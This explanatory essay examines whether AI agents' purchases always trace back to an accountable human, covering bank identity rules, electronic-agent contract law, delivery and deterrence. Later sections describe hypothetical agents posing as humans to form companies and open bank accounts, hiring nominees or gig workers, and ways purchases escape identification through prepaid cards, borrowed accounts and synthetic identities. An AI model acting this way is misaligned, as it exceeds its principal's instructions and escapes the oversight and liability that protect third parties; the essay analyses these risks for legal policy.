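# Why autonomous AI agents depend on some human's bank account and legal identity

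## What buying and receiving goods requires of a legal person

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions without a human approving each step. It can search a catalog, compare prices, fill in a checkout form and pay, but it cannot own what it buys. Only a legal person can own property, make contracts, hold a bank account, and sue or be sued. Human beings and some entities, such as companies, are legal persons, but software is not. An agent therefore buys for a person or firm, called its principal, and the law treats the agent's acts as the principal's own.

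This dependence interests people who think about the control of AI because it seems to guarantee that a human is behind every purchase. If so, police, courts and unpaid sellers always have someone to look for. The reliability of that guarantee depends on what the law requires at each stage of a purchase and on what anyone actually checks, and the two differ more often than one might expect.

For example, the owner of a plant nursery might use an agent to monitor her irrigation system and buy parts when something breaks. When a pump fails one night, the agent finds a $900 replacement at an online supplier, enters the owner's card details and the nursery's address, and clicks to accept the supplier's terms. Two days later, a driver leaves the pump by the greenhouse. Nobody at the nursery looked at the order before it went through, and a program took the order for the supplier.

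A name went into somebody's records when the card payment went through, when the contract was formed, and when the supplier printed the shipping label. Here it was the owner's name each time, though it didn't have to be.

### Who counts as a person

Legal personhood has little to do with having a mind. A company is a legal person because a legislature let people create companies by registering them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that a corporation can hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. An AI agent may negotiate better than most company directors and still have none of these powers. The paper proposes extending the corporate form to companies that AIs run and humans own.

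The law does not grant legal personhood just because it would be convenient. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, gives the example of ships. Maritime lawyers speak of a "ship's agent", and courts sometimes hold the ship itself liable, but for the purposes of agency law the ship's personhood is a fiction. The ship neither appoints its own agents nor instructs the lawyer who defends it. A child is a legal person with limited capacity. She may be unable to make a binding contract for herself, but if she is old enough to understand the task, she can make one for an adult who sends her to the shop. A program, unlike a child, is not a legal person. It cannot be a party to a contract or, strictly speaking, anyone's agent, because agency is a relationship between persons.

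### Payment: the bank's customer

The agent pays the supplier $900 with a card that a bank issued to the nursery owner. The bank put her name on the card after checking who she was, a process banks call know your customer, or KYC. In the United States, the core of KYC is a federal regulation, 31 CFR 1020.220, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. Its current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

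Before it opens an account for an individual, the bank must obtain a name, a date of birth, a street address and an identification number. For an American, this is a taxpayer number, usually the Social Security number. A foreigner can give a passport number and the country of issue, or the number of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. A company must give its name, a physical location and its own taxpayer number. For credit card accounts, the bank may get the details from a third party, as long as it has them before it extends credit.

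The bank must also verify these details, though it can do so within a reasonable time after the account opens. It needs only a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It can check documents, such as an unexpired driver's license for a human or certified articles of incorporation for a company. It can also verify the customer without documents, by comparing the information they gave with a credit bureau's file or a public database, or by checking references with other banks. It must compare the name with the government's lists of suspected terrorists and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. It also needs a plan for customers it cannot verify, covering when to refuse the account, how far the customer may use it while the bank tries to verify them, when to close it and when to report suspicious activity.

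The regulation does not mention software, but it excludes AI agents through its definition of a customer, which FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* gives as "a person that opens a new account". The general definition of a person, also in the eCFR, covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, various associations and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". An agent is none of these. It therefore has no passport or articles of incorporation to show, and forged documents would not make it eligible to be a customer.

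The drafters anticipated accounts for entities that are not legal persons, and gave a civic club as their example. The bank's customer is then the individual who opens the account on the club's behalf. Likewise, when an adult opens an account for a child who lacks legal capacity, the customer is the adult. If a court treated an AI agent like a civic club, the bank would still have a human's name on file as the customer.

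However, the definition of a person ends by including anything the law recognizes as a legal personality. If a legislature granted software that status, software could probably become a bank customer without any change to the banking rules.

The timing of the check also matters. Someone who already has an account with the bank does not count as a customer under the rule, provided the bank reasonably believes it knows who she is. So nobody repeated the check on the night of the pump order. The bank's systems checked the card number, the available credit and whether the charge resembled fraud, but could not detect whether the nursery owner or a program had typed the digits. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for the link between an AI's act and some human principal, and they compare establishing that link to KYC. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the customer identification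 rule ties a person to an *account*. Tying that person to an individual purchase requires assuming that the account holder is also the one directing it.

The bank relies more on this assumption when the account belongs to a company. If the nursery were a corporation, the bank would verify that the corporation existed. Under the identification rule, it would look into the individuals with authority over the account only if its risk assessment called for it and the other methods had failed. A separate federal rule narrows this gap by having banks ask for the company's main owners and one person who runs it. Neither rule gives the bank a list of the software that will spend the money.

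Other countries have similar rules, largely because they follow the same international standard against money laundering, set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris. Its tenth recommendation is that countries ban anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names, and require banks to identify each customer and the human who ultimately owns or controls that customer. The recommendations are not directly binding, but the FATF reviews countries against them and publishes the names of those that fall badly short. Britain put the standard into law in its Money Laundering Regulations 2017. Regulation 28 requires a bank to identify the customer, verify the identity from a reliable source independent of the customer, and assess what the customer wants the relationship for.

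### Payments that carry little identity

All of these duties fall on banks and other financial firms. An American business that sells pumps has no general duty to find out who its customers are, but if one pays more than $10,000 in cash, it must report that buyer's identity to the government. Many online shops offer guest checkout, where the buyer types a name, an address and an email without creating an account. Usually nobody verifies the name. A common automated check compares the digits in the billing address and the ZIP code with the card issuer's records, often without checking the name. The supplier cares about whether the payment could later be reversed.

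Guest checkout with an ordinary card does little to hide the buyer, since the bank still knows its account holder and investigators can ask the bank. Prepaid cards remove that way of identifying the buyer. US rules place identification duties on companies that run a "prepaid program", but the definition in the eCFR excludes cards that can hold no more than $1,000 and do not let anyone load, spend or withdraw more than that in a day. To be excluded, these cards must also block international transfers, transfers between cardholders, and top-ups from outside the banking system. A card that works only at a particular retailer or chain is also excluded if it can hold no more than $2,000. Bank regulators do not regard a card as an account if its holder cannot reload it and it gives no access to credit, so the bank that issues it need not identify the holder.

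A $900 pump fits under either ceiling, with a little room for tax. Someone who bought such a card with cash could give the number to an agent, and the agent could pay for the pump without any bank knowing whose money it was. Self-held wallets, cryptocurrency accounts that anyone can create without an identity check, make this possible with no ceiling.

### Contract: the buyer's click

When the agent clicked "accept", it made a contract for the nursery owner. This used to trouble lawyers, because a contract is supposed to rest on the intentions of two parties. The owner was asleep and the supplier's website is a program, so it is hard to say who intended anything when the contract was made.

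American law settled the matter with a model statute, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls software like the nursery's an "electronic agent", meaning a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without an individual reviewing it. The word "agent" is slightly misleading, because the commissioners thought of such a program as a tool with "no independent volition of its own".

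Section 14 covers whether a contract exists. Two electronic agents can form one "even if no individual was aware of" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. The commissioners explained in their comments that the missing intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so the nursery owner supplied the intention when she set up the agent. States adopted this rule largely unchanged; the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* has it in nearly the same words.

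Section 9 covers whose contract it is. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was her act, which includes the acts of her employees and electronic agents. The commissioners gave three examples of such purchase orders: a person types her name at the bottom of an email, her employee types it with her authority, or her computer, programmed to reorder goods according to inventory levels, issues an order with her name on it. The last example is equivalent to the pump order, but with 1990s technology. The commissioners conceded that the rule might seem too obvious to write down, but they included it so that nobody could attribute the order to the machine.

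The older, judge-made law of agency leads to the same result. Its standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which is not law but which courts often follow. The commentary on section 1.04, which defines "person", treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them and says that at present a program can be neither a principal nor an agent. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, groups the "electronic agent" with the typewriter, the calculator and the fax machine.

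Classing software as a tool gives the nursery owner fewer ways to escape liability than she would have with staff. When an employee causes harm on an errand of his own, which lawyers call a frolic, the employer may escape liability. DeMott argues that a program cannot go on a frolic. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, agency law leaves the user where she would be if her fax machine had malfunctioned.

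The fax machine comparison may fit current agents less well. DeMott was writing in about 2006 about programs that transact within constraints set by their programmers. The commissioners had the same sort of program in mind, but they added that, within the useful life of the Act, developments in AI might produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition to match. They did not say what that interpretation would be. An agent that picks its own supplier and revises its plan when that supplier is out of stock is surely the kind they meant.

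The newest text on the subject, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, still treats software as a tool, even when its behavior is unpredictable. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but more than 90 states have enacted an earlier UNCITRAL text on electronic commerce. Under article 5, the lack of human review is not by itself a ground for denying a contract's validity. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action was. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality".

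It can be unclear who "uses" an agent. The nursery owner probably rents hers from one company, which may have built it on a model that another company trained. The drafters look for the person with the strongest link to the particular action. They suggest weighing who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. For the pump, nearly all of these factors point to the nursery owner, because she started the agent, told it what to look after, and has the pump. The company that runs the agent has more control over the software than she does, which could matter if the agent bought something that nobody at the nursery wanted or used.

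Attributing the order to the owner also doesn't settle what she owes. Suppose the agent had ordered ninety pumps. Under article 7, the order would still be hers. Article 8, which countries may leave out, would stop the supplier from relying on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. The American Act would give her less protection. Section 10 lets an individual undo her own mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent if she meets certain conditions, such as giving prompt notice. A mistake by her own agent falls under the general law of mistake, unless she and the supplier had agreed on a procedure for catching errors.

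The supplier's system stored whatever buyer's name the agent typed, and contract law does not require anyone to verify it at the time. Proof is needed only if there is a dispute later. Under section 9, the supplier can prove in any manner that the order was the owner's act. The commissioners mention PINs, cryptographic keys and security procedures, which help to answer a claim that a hacker intervened. Evidence of forgery can defeat the attribution. UNCITRAL was explicit that article 7 does not resolve whether the message really came from the person it names. The article attributes the output to a person instead of the machine and leaves that question to other law.

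A 2006 Massachusetts federal case, which DeMott recounts, shows that even when everyone involved is human, a seller may be unable to collect from the company named in its records. A scrap buyer emailed the railroad company CSX about some retired railcars, saying he was from two firms, one of which was Recovery Express, and using an email address at Recovery Express's domain. CSX sent him its sales forms. He dismantled the railcars in CSX's yard and hauled them away, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost, because giving someone an email address does not tell others that he may buy railcars on the company's behalf.

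### Delivery: the name on the box

A shipping document names a *consignee*, the person who is to receive the goods. The Uniform Commercial Code, the body of state law that governs sales of goods in the US, defines a sale as the passing of *title*, or ownership, from a seller to a buyer for a price, and it defines a buyer as a person. Title to the pump therefore passes to the nursery owner and never to the agent. It usually passes when the supplier hands the box to the carrier or, if the supplier agreed to deliver to her door, when the driver offers her the box there.

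No one checks any of this when a pump is sold. Cars and houses have title documents and public registers, so an official sees the new owner's name when they are transferred. Ownership of a pump passes by operation of law without any such record, and anyone who wanted to know the owner would have to reconstruct the sale.

The consignee's name matters in commercial freight because a carrier that hands a container to the wrong party may have to pay for the contents. With a parcel, the name on the label comes from the checkout form, and the driver's job is to get the box to the address. Many parcels need only an address and someone to pick them up. That person does not have to be there at delivery, since drivers leave boxes on porches and parcel lockers open for anyone with the code.

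A supplier that ships a $900 pump may well pay extra for a signature, mostly to protect itself against a customer who claims that the box never came. The usual service accepts a signature from anyone at the address, so a nursery employee or a visitor standing by the gate could sign. Pump sellers rarely need the stricter services. For alcohol, carriers ask for an adult and check proof of age, and under the US Postal Service's restricted delivery, the carrier hands the item only to the addressee or to someone the addressee has authorized.

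Private mailbox shops are the one part of American delivery with something like KYC. These businesses, which the Postal Service calls commercial mail receiving agencies, rent out an address and take in mail for their customers. Before the shop may receive a customer's mail from the Postal Service, the customer has to complete Form 1583, an application to have mail delivered through an agent (here, the shop). The form requires a name, a home address and two pieces of identification, one with a photograph, and the customer must sign it in front of a notary or the shop's staff, in person or over video. An AI agent could fill in the form but couldn't complete it, because even when a company rents the box, a human has to sign and show identification.

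As a result, someone who rents a mailbox to keep a home address private has to identify herself, while someone who sends the pump to a vacant house or a friend's porch does not. Ordinary delivery does require a person to carry the box away and bolt the pump down, but that person may be a handyman who doesn't know who sent for him.

### How firm the premise is

The same order could also be placed with the weakest identity check at each step. Somebody gives an agent the number of a $1,000 prepaid card bought with cash. The agent uses guest checkout under an invented name, and the driver leaves the box on the porch of a rental house. The pump arrives just as it did at the nursery. In law, a person still paid for it and owns it, because the law recognizes only persons as buyers, but nobody who handled the order has established who that person is.

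Agents clearly depend on a human's legal identity for bank accounts. A bank breaks the law if it opens an account without identifying a legal person, so software could hold one only if the law changed to count it as a legal person. Contracts depend on a human's identity formally, because the law attributes an agent's click to a person and never to the agent. In practice, the seller has to work out which person that is, and a seller who has already been paid has little reason to do so. Ordinary delivery depends on legal identity only weakly, because the name on a parcel mostly just helps whoever sorts the mail, except at mailbox shops and for restricted services.

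The pump's $900 price is below a limit that regulators set with gift cards in mind. One of those cards could not cover a $9,000 pump or weekly purchases of parts for years. A buyer who wanted to make purchases on that scale in dollars would eventually have to return to a bank and provide a date of birth.

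## The case that every purchase leads back to someone accountable

Software cannot hold a bank account, so anyone who wants an agent to keep buying things has to fund it with a legal person's money. Many lawyers who write about AI find this reassuring because it means some person or firm will be accountable if an agent's purchase does harm. In their view, the only remaining task is to identify that person or firm and apply legal rules that mostly exist already.

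The pump harmed nobody, so an order that causes harm tests this view better. Suppose the nursery owner tells her agent to deal with an aphid outbreak. The agent orders an insecticide that only certified applicators may buy, and the seller's website fails to check for a certificate. An employee loads the insecticide into a sprayer that the agent controls, and the beekeeper next door loses forty hives.

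### Duties among humans

Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, writes in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that the "key question for law" is how to divide rights and duties among people when robots and AI systems create benefits or cause injuries. He thinks of technology as something people use in their dealings with one another. On this account, the agent is only the means by which one neighbor harmed the other, and the dispute over the hives is between the beekeeper and the nursery owner, perhaps joined by the seller and a software company.

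Balkin limited his claim to "this early point in history", a qualification that Arbel and colleagues leave out when they quote him. But he has not retreated from the claim as agents have improved. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) still describes humans as "always the real parties in interest".

The later essay addresses the risk that people could escape liability by acting through a program. Much of the law depends on what someone intended, and a program does not intend anything in the way a person does. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of actual intent. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who design, maintain and use it to reasonable care.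 The law sometimes considers a person's actual state of mind in order to protect liberty. For instance, speakers might keep quiet if they could lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake. That reason does not apply to a program, because it has no liberty to protect.

This gives the beekeeper several ways to hold someone responsible. The nursery owner is responsible for harm the agent does on her behalf, just as she is bound by its contracts. She may also be liable for supervising it badly. A company that hosts the agent for others to use may be liable if it should have foreseen the harm. Replacing a human with a program does not lower anyone's duty of care, so if a careful human assistant would have checked the rules on insecticides, the owner cannot excuse the agent's failure to check them.

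Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an agent's conduct to people achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood. Some legislators go further and see personhood as a threat to accountability. In an email quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Senator Nichols of Idaho listed "individual accountability" among the things the state's ban on legal personhood for AI protects. Presumably the fear is that a program with legal personhood could take the blame in its owner's place.

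### Thin identity

A court cannot divide duties among people it has not found, or ask whether they were negligent, because negligence is a judgment about a particular person's conduct. Arbel and colleagues therefore call identifying the person in charge "the necessary first step" whenever a human should be liable. That step requires thin identity, which should link an AI's actions to the humans most able to control them.

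They illustrate the difficulty with a householder who lets an AI system speed up his home internet. The system makes seventeen copies of itself, queries another company's model, and sends out cheaper agents that query an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because some agent has been using a defense contractor's network. The agent that approved the connection gave a name and version number that nobody will claim as theirs, and some of the other agents no longer exist. The fault might lie with the householder, the mapping service or a stranger who set a trap for the householder's agents. To find out who is at fault, investigators have to tell the agents apart, or they may blame one person for what another person's agent did.

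They extend the comparison with KYC to licensing. If a government licensed the providers of medical or financial agents, customers would need to check that an agent came from a licensed provider, and the government would need to trace an unlicensed agent to whoever made it.

KYC applies to purchases directly, not just by analogy. Nobody had to pay to use the contractor's network, but the insecticide cost money, and the bank that supplied the money had already identified a customer. This is the best reason to expect thin identity to work better for shopping than for most other things agents do.

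Arbel and colleagues do not think this is enough on its own. They also want the law to act on AI agents directly, which requires what they call "thick identity."

### Separate records

Several businesses handle a purchase, and each keeps its own records. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes the process when software does the buying. Programs cannot read each other's memory, so they communicate through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what one program must send to get a particular response from another. Even a one-click order sends the shop a product number, a delivery address, card details and the user's credentials. The shop's system then contacts a payment company's system, which checks the credentials and the available funds. If the money has to move between institutions, more systems take part.

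After the insecticide order, the bank has the owner's identity file and a record of the charge. The seller has the order, an email address and usually the internet address the order came from. The carrier has the delivery address and perhaps a photograph of the box by the greenhouse. If the agent runs on a company's servers, that company has billing records too. A buyer who wants to stay hidden has to keep her real name out of all these files, and she cannot edit them later.

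However, as with the pump, probably only the bank has checked the buyer's name. The separate records are more useful to an investigator afterwards, because they may disagree. If the card belongs to a retired teacher in Ohio and the box went to a greenhouse in Oregon, the investigator has reason to doubt that the teacher was the buyer, and has an address to visit.

This works only if the records are independent. If a friend lets the buyer use his card, email account and delivery address, the records will all match, but they will identify the friend instead of the buyer.

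### A few regulated gatekeepers

Amazon's chief executive has predicted billions of agents, but far fewer companies will handle their payments and deliveries. The United States has a few thousand banks, two networks carry most of its card payments, and a handful of carriers deliver most of its parcels. If a regulator changes what banks must check, it affects every agent that pays through a bank, without having to find the agents or know who wrote them.

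Copying an agent does not get around this. A thousand copies of the nursery's agent still share one card and one credit limit, and if the bank cancels the card, it stops working for all of them.

Desai and Riedl use a related argument against Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor who has warned that an agent might do something unwelcome, such as order a thousand pizzas. An agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation, so the pizzeria's system can refuse the order, as can the payment company's. They also think that a seller's system could make software disclose its principal more reliably than the law makes humans do so. A human agent who conceals whom he works for becomes a party to the contract himself, which gives him a reason to disclose it. That liability does not deter software, but a seller's system can reject any order that does not name a principal. Somebody still has to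 check that the name is accurate, because a required field only ensures that something is entered.

Relying on banks in this way has some precedent. Around 2010, people who sold pills and fake watches through spam could replace a blocked web address for about a dollar. Few banks would knowingly process their card payments, and arranging a new account took days or weeks, so the banks were a much better place to apply pressure. But those sellers needed lasting accounts to receive money, while a dishonest buyer may need a card that works only once.

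The argument is weaker for carriers, because they seldom have to identify recipients. A legislature could require them to, but that would considerably inconvenience everyone who receives parcels.

### Supervision by someone who expects to be named

Records and gatekeepers help find someone after the harm, and the prospect of being found might also prevent some of it. If the nursery owner expects the beekeeper's lawyer to reach her, she has a reason to cap the agent's spending, approve chemical purchases herself and review its orders weekly. The negligent supervision rule that Ayres and Balkin favor would strengthen that reason, since a court would ask what she had done to control the agent.

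Kolt (2026) doubts that this kind of supervision will be effective. He argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents (monitoring, incentives and enforcement) may fail with AI agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because a developer can build software that has to report to its user, whereas an employee can choose to withhold information.

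For purchases, the optimists seem to be right, at least about feasibility. An owner can refuse to pay for an insecticide without understanding why the agent chose it. But approving every order takes away much of the benefit of having an agent, and Arbel and colleagues point out that the cost of surveillance can exceed the value of delegating. Most owners would probably review only orders above some amount, say $500, so a $200 case of insecticide would go through without their approval.

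### What tracing leaves open

Tracing starts only after the harm is done, because nobody has a reason to compare the bank's file with the carrier's until the insecticide has arrived and the bees have died. The delay is tolerable for most purchases because money can compensate for the loss, as it can for the beekeeper's hives, but it is much less tolerable if the goods could kill people. To stop the sale, the seller would have had to ask for the applicator's certificate, which shows whether the buyer is allowed to have the insecticide, not who will pay for it.

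The view also allows that the person named in the records may not have foreseen the purchase. Balkin calls unpredictable conduct by AI systems "emergent" and concedes that it strains the law. The possible defendants include the owner, operator, retailer, programmers, and designers of the hardware and operating system. Each could have foreseen that something might go wrong someday, but perhaps not a particular injury at a particular time. The law could impose liability without fault, but Balkin warns that this might stifle innovation and be inappropriate in criminal cases.

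So the nursery owner could be easy to find and still owe the beekeeper nothing. Her contract with the seller is simpler, because the law already treats the agent's order as hers. Negligence law already uses an objective standard, but the beekeeper has to show that the owner fell below it. Where the law now requires proof of knowledge or purpose, Ayres and Balkin propose a reasonableness test for people who use AI, but a court need not accept it.

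Sometimes there may be no responsible person to find, a problem Shruti Rajagopalan addresses in a paper whose abstract appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, she writes, nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent can act without one. Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines, including agency law, negligence and strict liability, on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, and finds that each fails because the responsible person is missing. Her remedy includes registration and identification, to put a human "back at the end of the chain". Like those who rely on tracing, she wants to be able to reach a responsible human, but she does not assume that one is already there.

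### Deterrence as a product

The deterrent effect depends on several steps, all of which have to succeed. The formula below is an illustration and does not come from any of these authors. It gives the penalty that an agent's controller, the person who actually directs it, can expect after a harmful purchase:

*expected penalty = chance that the records name someone × chance that the named person is the controller × chance that this person is held responsible × penalty*

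The figures in the table are invented, and each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Controllers mostly use their own accounts in the first column and other people's in the second.

| | Own accounts | Other people's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Records name someone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Named person is the controller | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Controller is held responsible | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Penalty | $50,000 | $50,000 |
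| **Expected penalty** | **$25,650** | **$2,850** |

Suppose the nursery owner could certainly have prevented the harm by approving chemical orders herself, at a cost of $5,000 in time and delays. Doing so would be worthwhile in the first column but not in the second, although only one figure has changed. Better records would hardly help, because the expected penalty would rise only to $3,000 even if they always identified someone. A legislature could restore the original deterrent by raising the penalty to $450,000, but many small businesses could not pay that much, and courts would sometimes impose it on the wrong person.

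A low value for any other factor in the product would have the same effect. Arbel and colleagues note that the principal may be abroad, dead, insolvent or hard to locate, any of which could reduce the chance of holding the right person responsible or collecting from them. They add that a penalty does not deter harm the human could not practicably have prevented. The formula leaves this out because it measures only what the controller can expect to pay. It also assumes that somebody notices the harm and investigates.

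### The motive to hide

Arbel and colleagues concede that people who use agents have a reason to obscure their connection to those agents. This is true of honest users as well as criminals, because anyone who uses an agent risks liability for what it does. Other things being equal, users will prefer that an agent's actions be hard to trace. Obscuring the connection is also easy, because starting a new instance of an AI model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or setting up a corporate one.

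New instances of an agent are easy to make, but this matters less for purchases than for other conduct because a new instance does not come with a bank account. Still, if twenty instances and a stranger's agent have all had access to the nursery's card, the bank can identify whose card paid for the insecticide but not whose instructions led to the order.

The motive to hide is a bigger problem for the argument about supervision. Someone who expects to be identified from the records can supervise her agent or arrange for the records to point to someone else. Suppose an acquaintance will lend the nursery owner his account for $500, which moves her from the first column of the table to the second. Hiding then costs her $500 plus an expected penalty of $2,850. The total of $3,350 is less than the $5,000 for supervision, so hiding is cheaper unless she fears a separate punishment for the deception.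 A penalty of about $80,000 would make supervision cheaper again. But if the borrowed account led back to her only one time in a hundred, the penalty would have to be about $790,000.

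## The case that borrowed and stolen identities break the link

A bank's identity checks lead to a person, but skeptics doubt that it is always the right one. The checks establish whose name is on an account. To hold someone accountable for what an agent bought, a court needs to know who controlled the agent. For most households and businesses, the account holder and the controller are the same, so it is easy to forget that nobody has verified this.

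The worry is older than AI agents. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian attorney, describes a thought experiment that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986. A company gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own stock until it has no owner. Outsiders would hardly notice, because the products and paperwork would look the same. The attorney concludes that the law should judge an arrangement by who or what controls it rather than by its paperwork.

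The records of a purchase are the bank's file and the order. How accurately they identify the controller depends on how the controller got the account.

### Five ways to pay for the pump

Suppose that a few months after the $900 pump arrives, the police want to know who ordered it. If the nursery owner used her own card, they only need to visit her. She could have foreseen that visit when she set up the agent, so any deterrence the law provides reaches the person who can act on it.

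Suppose a controller who wants to avoid being found borrows someone else's identity by paying to use his card. The bank's records are accurate, because the cardholder proved who he was when he opened the account, so the police go to him. If he used to work with the controller, he may be able to identify him in one conversation. If he answered an advertisement, he may have little to give the police except a username and a record of what he earned. He risks prosecution himself, but that protects other people only if it makes him ask what the account is for.

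A nominee lends his name to a company by appearing as its director or shareholder and opening its bank account, while someone else gives the instructions. This is lawful in many countries, and many nominees' clients have nothing to hide. American banks can generally rely on what a company tells them about its owners and managers, unless they have reason to doubt it. A company can also order parts every week for years without looking suspicious.

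A victim of identity theft, by contrast, has agreed to nothing, and no penalty could have made her supervise an agent she had never heard of. If the thief uses her existing card, she sees a $900 charge on her statement and disputes it, which tends to shut the account down quickly. The police may reach her before she sees the charge, but she can tell them only that she did not buy a pump. If the thief opened a new account in her name, she may take much longer to find out.

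A synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and made-up details. Nobody complains about it, because the customer in the bank's file does not exist. If one of the details is a real Social Security number, the police may go to the home of its owner, who could be a child. Otherwise they have to start from the delivery address, which may also be borrowed, for instance from someone who forwards parcels for a fee.

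| Arrangement | Name in the records | Controller | Whom police or a court reach first | What is left of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | The owner | The owner | The owner | Whatever the law provides |
| Account lent for pay | The lender | Whoever pays the lender | The lender | The lender fears prosecution; the controller fears that the lender will talk |
| Nominee fronting a firm | The firm and the nominee | Whoever instructs the nominee | The nominee | Much the same, if the nominee knows the client |
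| Stolen identity | The victim | The thief | The victim | The risk that other records lead to the thief |
| Synthetic identity | An invented person | Whoever uses the invention | Possibly the owner of a real detail, possibly nobody | The risk that other records lead to the user |

Stricter identity checks would help only with stolen and synthetic identities. Even a bank that could perfectly verify its customers' identities would still open accounts for nominees and people who lend their identities, because both are telling the truth about who they are. To catch them, the bank would have to find out who is giving them instructions, which a passport doesn't show.

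None of this requires AI. A human bookkeeper could place the same five orders, and the table would hardly change.

### When nobody is behind the name

There is always a controller behind a human bookkeeper, and a patient investigator might find him, but an agent might have no controller at all.

In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network describes how this might happen. Someone asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe, and the agent decides to sell the shoes to find out whether they appeal. It poses as a human to found a company, or buys an existing one, and then poses as a human again to open a bank account. The person who made the request asked only for a design and doesn't know that the agent has started a business.

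Knobel speculates that companies without humans may already exist. He cites no example, but he points out that few countries publish the ownership records outsiders would need to look for one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in 2024 that a lack of legal standing did not look like a decisive barrier to AI agents operating outside human control.

Deterrence is weaker when an agent has no controller than when its controller is hidden. A larger fine can make up for a low chance of identifying a hidden controller from the records, at least on paper. If there is no controller, that chance is zero, so the expected penalty is zero however large the fine.

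Knobel adds that prison does not deter software. Arbel and colleagues are less pessimistic about deterring the agent itself. They argue that an agent pursues goals, and that a competent one will avoid conduct that brings it more loss than gain. But the sanction has to reach the agent that misbehaved. That is hard when the agent uses a borrowed account, because the money a court would seize is in the lender's name, and the agent may be able to carry on with someone else's account.

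Knobel also suggests that if a registry insisted on seeing a person, an agent might remotely hire a nominee to go in on its behalf. This helps the other side, because at least one human would then be involved, "even if only nominally."

A nominal human would at least give the police someone to question. But a man who signed some papers for a fee and never sees the account can't cap the agent's spending or stop an order for insecticide, as the nursery owner can, even though he has the same legal role.

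To make the human's role less nominal, Knobel would require at least one human in every company and hold that person liable when nobody else is closely involved. Countries could also require that person to live there and a licensed professional to confirm that the person exists. Knobel would suspend remote company formation and require people to appear in person until officials can reliably detect AI-generated video. Someone who faced that liability would presumably want to see the company's accounts before signing, or would charge much more. The proposal would probably leave fewer nominees, and those who remained would ask more questions, though someone with no assets and little to lose might still take the fee.

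### Agents that hire people

An agent that wanted a nominee, or just someone to collect a pump, would have to find that person. People who need accomplices have usually relied on acquaintances or closed forums, which is slow. Since February 2026, AI agents have had a public alternative in RentAHuman, a website where they can post paid tasks and choose who does them. The site advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, and its front page lists collecting a package as a possible errand.

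*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings that were publicly visible about two weeks after the launch. Some listings advertised 500 places each, and all 303 together advertised 12,049. Ninety-nine of the listings came through channels built for software. The busiest account on those channels posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different display names, one of them "Claude". A person with a simple script could do the same, but an agent could also write each listing, read the applications and reply to all of them.

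The workers had no good way to tell whether a requester was a person or software. The site labels each requester, and it labeled 300 of the 303 as human, including nearly all of the listings from the software channels. Unlike an ordinary accomplice, who has at least formed some judgment of the person he is helping, a worker on such a site has only a text description and may never suspect that software wrote it.

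Some of the listings resembled the arrangements in the table. One offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Another was for someone to attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's professional profile. But Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the account listings to humans using automation. They have weaker evidence of agents acting on their own. A coding assistant seemed to be outsourcing parts of its work, and another agent requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. They could not rule out a human operator in either case.

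An application is also a long way from a completed job. Workers had filled fewer than 3% of the advertised places.

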